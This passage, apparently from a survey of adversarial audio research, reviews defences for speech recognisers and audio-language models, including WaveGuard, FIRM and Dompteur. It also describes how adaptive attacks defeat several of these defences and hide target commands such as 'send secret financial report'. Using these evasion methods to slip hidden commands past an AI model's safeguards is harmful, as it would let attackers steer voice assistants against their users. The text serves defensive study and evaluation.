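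A study of audio CAPTCHAs found much less benefit. Websites use these spoken puzzles to tell people from programs, but programs can solve them with a speech recogniser. In *aaeCAPTCHA*, Hossen and Hei (2022) added perturbations to the puzzles to make recognisers fail. Someone running such a program would want to clean the audio, so the researchers tested down-sampling, filtering, compression and rounding, and found these methods mostly ineffective.

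The different goal may explain much of this. Any wrong transcript is enough for the website, whereas most of the attacks in the table had to produce a particular command or identity. The perturbation can also be louder, because it is acceptable for people to notice something odd as long as they can still solve the puzzle. Hossen and Hei report a moderate loss of usability.

### Comparing two transcripts

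A transformation can be useful even if it doesn't recover the original words. If the transcript changes greatly after a mild change to the audio, the audio is suspicious.

Rajaratnam and colleagues tested this idea on a small model that recognises single words. They raised an alarm whenever filtering or compression changed the model's answer. A band-pass filter, which removes both high and low frequencies, caught 40.6% of attacks, while the speech codec Speex caught 88.5%. When they required at least two of six methods to change the answer, they caught 91.2%, and 93.5% of the alarms were correct in a test where half the recordings were attacks.

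The model had correctly recognised only 40.4% of the ordinary recordings that triggered false alarms, compared with 92.7% of the other ordinary recordings. A changed answer can therefore mean that the model was unsure, even when no attacker was involved.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, extended the method to whole sentences:

1. The recogniser transcribes the audio as it arrived.
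2. The software transforms a copy of the audio, and the recogniser transcribes the copy.
3. The software counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. It divides this number by the length of the longer transcript.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software reports an attack. For DeepSpeech, the thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the transformation.

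In one example, an attack made DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the transcript was "srown to withe cot gom", which matches neither the attacker's text nor the speaker's. But the transcripts before and after filtering differ by 10 edits in 22 characters, or 0.45, which is above the 0.32 threshold for filtering.

Hussain and colleagues compared five transformations:

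- Down-sampling reduces the audio from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second, and interpolation restores the original rate.
- Rounding leaves only 64 possible values for each sample. It can move a sample by up to 512 units on the usual 16-bit scale, while the DeepSpeech attack in this test changed samples by about 100 at most.
- Filtering weakens frequencies far above or below the centre of the recording's spectrum.
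- Mel inversion converts the audio into 80 mel bands and rebuilds a waveform from them. The phase and fine detail are lost, so the software has to estimate them.
- Linear predictive coding describes the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract with 20 numbers for each 25-millisecond stretch, then rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through those resonances.

The researchers tested these transformations on 100 recordings, using attacks on DeepSpeech and Google's recogniser Lingvo. Every transformation identified targeted attacks with at least 95% accuracy, even attacks built to survive the acoustics of a room. Accuracy was 83% to 92% for an untargeted attack, which garbles the original words instead of replacing them. The transcripts with and without the transformation therefore differ less.

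For two of the targeted attacks, the detector could catch nearly all samples with no false alarms. But the false alarms were measured on 100 ordinary recordings, too few to rule out a rate of up to about 3%. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, that would mean a false alarm roughly every other day.

The detector also has to transcribe each recording twice. The two transcriptions can run in parallel, and the slowest transformation took about 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech.

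### An attacker who knows the transformation

A fixed transformation *g* is one more step of preprocessing. An attacker who knows it can include it in the optimisation, as with any other filter or codec. WaveGuard makes the task somewhat harder because the attacker's text *y* has to appear in both transcripts. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation *d* that makes this sum small:

*L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*g*(*x* + *d*)), *y*)

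Here *f* stands for the whole recogniser. Hussain and colleagues ran this attack against their own detector and allowed increasingly strong perturbations. The table gives the largest change to any sample as a share of the recording's peak. A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Largest change | Exact target text after transformation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
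| Filtering | 0.6% | 72% | 50% |
| Rounding | 1.5% | 81% | 50% |
| Down-sampling | 2.3% | 78% | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 3.4% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Mel inversion | 6.7% | 0% | 84% |
| Mel inversion | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 3.4% | 0% | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 6.7% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Linear predictive coding | 15% | 73% | 50% |

Without any defence, the attack needed a change of 0.5%, so filtering barely increased the change the attacker had to make. Down-sampling was the hardest of the three simple methods to defeat, but the perturbation that defeated it was quieter relative to the speech than the background noise in a quiet room is relative to a person talking.

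Mel inversion and linear predictive coding forced the attacker to use a perturbation that was easy to hear. Both keep roughly what a listener needs to understand speech and discard much of the rest, so a perturbation survives only if it changes the speech-like part of the sound. Mel inversion helps even a recogniser that already computes mel bands, because rebuilding the waveform changes the bands the recogniser then computes.

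The detector did well against attackers who didn't know about it. Attacks built for the undefended model almost never evaded detection with mel inversion or linear predictive coding, even when the researchers amplified the perturbation to about half the recording's peak.

A defence can also look strong because the attack on it was weak. Hussain and colleagues first attacked linear predictive coding using the approximate gradient that attackers commonly use for codecs. The detector caught every sample, even when the perturbations were louder than the speech. They then wrote a differentiable version of the transformation, and the defence failed at 15%.

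An adaptive attack also defeated an earlier detector, which transcribed the first part of a recording alone and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tried several adaptive attacks, and none had worked. Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later fooled it every time, with little added perturbation, by including cuts at several points in the optimisation.

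In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of narrowing a filter. They trained separate versions of the Kaldi recogniser on different frequency bands and attacked each version with full knowledge of its filter.

| Band kept | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.8 dB |
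| 300–5,000 Hz | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.3 dB |

Restricting the audio to the narrowest band stopped some attacks, but the perturbations in those that succeeded were hardly louder than before, because the attacker had moved them into the remaining band.

### What randomness adds

If the transformation changes unpredictably each time, the attacker can't optimise for one fixed version. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, built a detector on this principle. Like WaveGuard, it compares transcripts with and without a transformation, in this case a filter that computes each output sample *y*[*i*] from recent inputs and its own recent outputs:

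*y*[*i*] = *c*₀*x*[*i*] + *c*₁*x*[*i*−1] + *c*₂*x*[*i*−2] + *c*₃*y*[*i*−1] + *c*₄*y*[*i*−2]

The software draws new random weights *c* for every sample and scales them to add up to 1. Each output is therefore a weighted average, which smooths the sound and weakens high frequencies, but the exact effect varies from sample to sample.

The researchers scored detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter with fixed weights scored between 0.88 and 1 against attackers who were unaware of it. When attackers took the filter into account, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.76. The random filter still scored at least 0.96 against attackers who knew how it worked, with false alarms on up to 8% of ordinary recordings.

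This is encouraging but not conclusive. Each random output depends on all earlier ones, so exact gradients take a great deal of computation, and Tao and colleagues attacked a simplified version of the filter instead. They acknowledge that an attacker who models the filter and its randomness better might evade it. An attacker can also average the loss over many random draws, as the over-the-air attacks do, and accept a louder perturbation. Randomness therefore mainly makes attacks harder. It may help most against attacks that rely on repeated queries, such as FakeBob, because the same audio can get a different answer each time.

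Random settings have since become part of the standard tests. Speech tokenisers turn audio into discrete symbols for a language model, and *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tests an attack on them against transformations borrowed from WaveGuard. One lowers the sample rate from 24,000 Hz to 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 Hz, chosen at random, and then restores it. Another keeps only a band around a randomly chosen frequency. The tests also include AudioPure, a defence that adds noise to the audio and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attack's perturbation.

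### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues assumed that a determined attacker will always find some adversarial audio. In the extreme case, the attacker can replace the whole recording with a spoken command. The researchers therefore tried to make every successful attack audible.

Their system, Dompteur, calculates the masking threshold *H* for each frequency and moment, using a model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard. It sets a component of strength *S* to zero if:

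*S* ≤ *H* + Φ

Filtering with a margin Φ of zero removes only sound that is inaudible according to the model of hearing. A larger margin also removes faint audible sound. The system then discards everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch on audio processed this way.

Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost when the software removed inaudible sound. An unmodified Kaldi model had a word error rate of 5.90% on ordinary recordings and 8.74% on the processed audio, so it had been using information that people cannot hear. The retrained model's error rate on the processed audio was 6.10%, rising to 7.83% with a margin of 14 decibels.

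To test the defence, the researchers adapted the psychoacoustic attack by Schönherr and colleagues for an attacker with full knowledge of the model and both filters. The original version, which hides the perturbation below the threshold of hearing, never worked against Dompteur. The researchers used the adapted version to try to get 50 speech recordings transcribed as "send secret financial report". A negative signal-to-noise ratio means the perturbation was stronger than the speech.

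| System attacked | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, hidden perturbation | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels of noise. This figure comes from comparing the first row with the 12-decibel margin, where the average is based on only two successful attacks. The increase of about 13 decibels at the 6-decibel margin is a sounder estimate, because 46 attacks succeeded there. That increase still makes the perturbation about 4.7 times larger in amplitude.

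Attacks were easier to hide in music. With a margin of zero, attacks hidden in music were no louder, relative to the original audio, than attacks on unmodified Kaldi that were not designed to be hidden. They became clearly louder only when the margin was 6 decibels or more.

The researchers also asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of original recordings and the cleanest available attacked ones. This choice favoured the attacker, but participants could still easily tell the two apart.

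A bystander who hears the noise might still not recognise an attack and might blame a bad loudspeaker instead, as many listeners did with CommanderSong. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards a system that an attacker could fool only by making the command itself intelligible. Dompteur probably offers little protection against hidden voice commands, which are already audible.

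### Tests on newer models

Dompteur and WaveGuard used recognisers that are now several generations old. In their more recent tests on Whisper, Wong and Shen measured how much of an attack's power survives a defence. They compared the errors that the attack adds when the defence is on with those it adds when the defence is off:

retained power = (errors with attack and defence − errors with defence alone) / (errors with attack − errors without attack)

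This measure can make a bad defence look good. Suppose an attack makes every word wrong with or without a filter, and the filter alone raises the error rate on ordinary speech from 5% to 50%. The retained power falls to 53%, although the filter has not reduced errors under attack. Evaluations should therefore report the filter's effect on ordinary speech separately.

Results for audio-language models depend heavily on the model and the transformation. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, an attack on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal succeeded 69.6% of the time both with and without MP3 compression, and 73.9% of the time with added noise. Resampling weakened the attack, as described earlier.

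Sadasivan and colleagues applied noise reduction to sounds that make Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen". At full strength, it stopped every attack played aloud and recorded with an iPhone, but the original audio file still worked 70% of the time. At every weaker setting, both the recordings and the original file worked every time. They conclude that simple processing can counter their attack in the real world. That may be too optimistic, because they had not optimised these sounds to survive noise reduction, and an attacker who expected this defence could do so.
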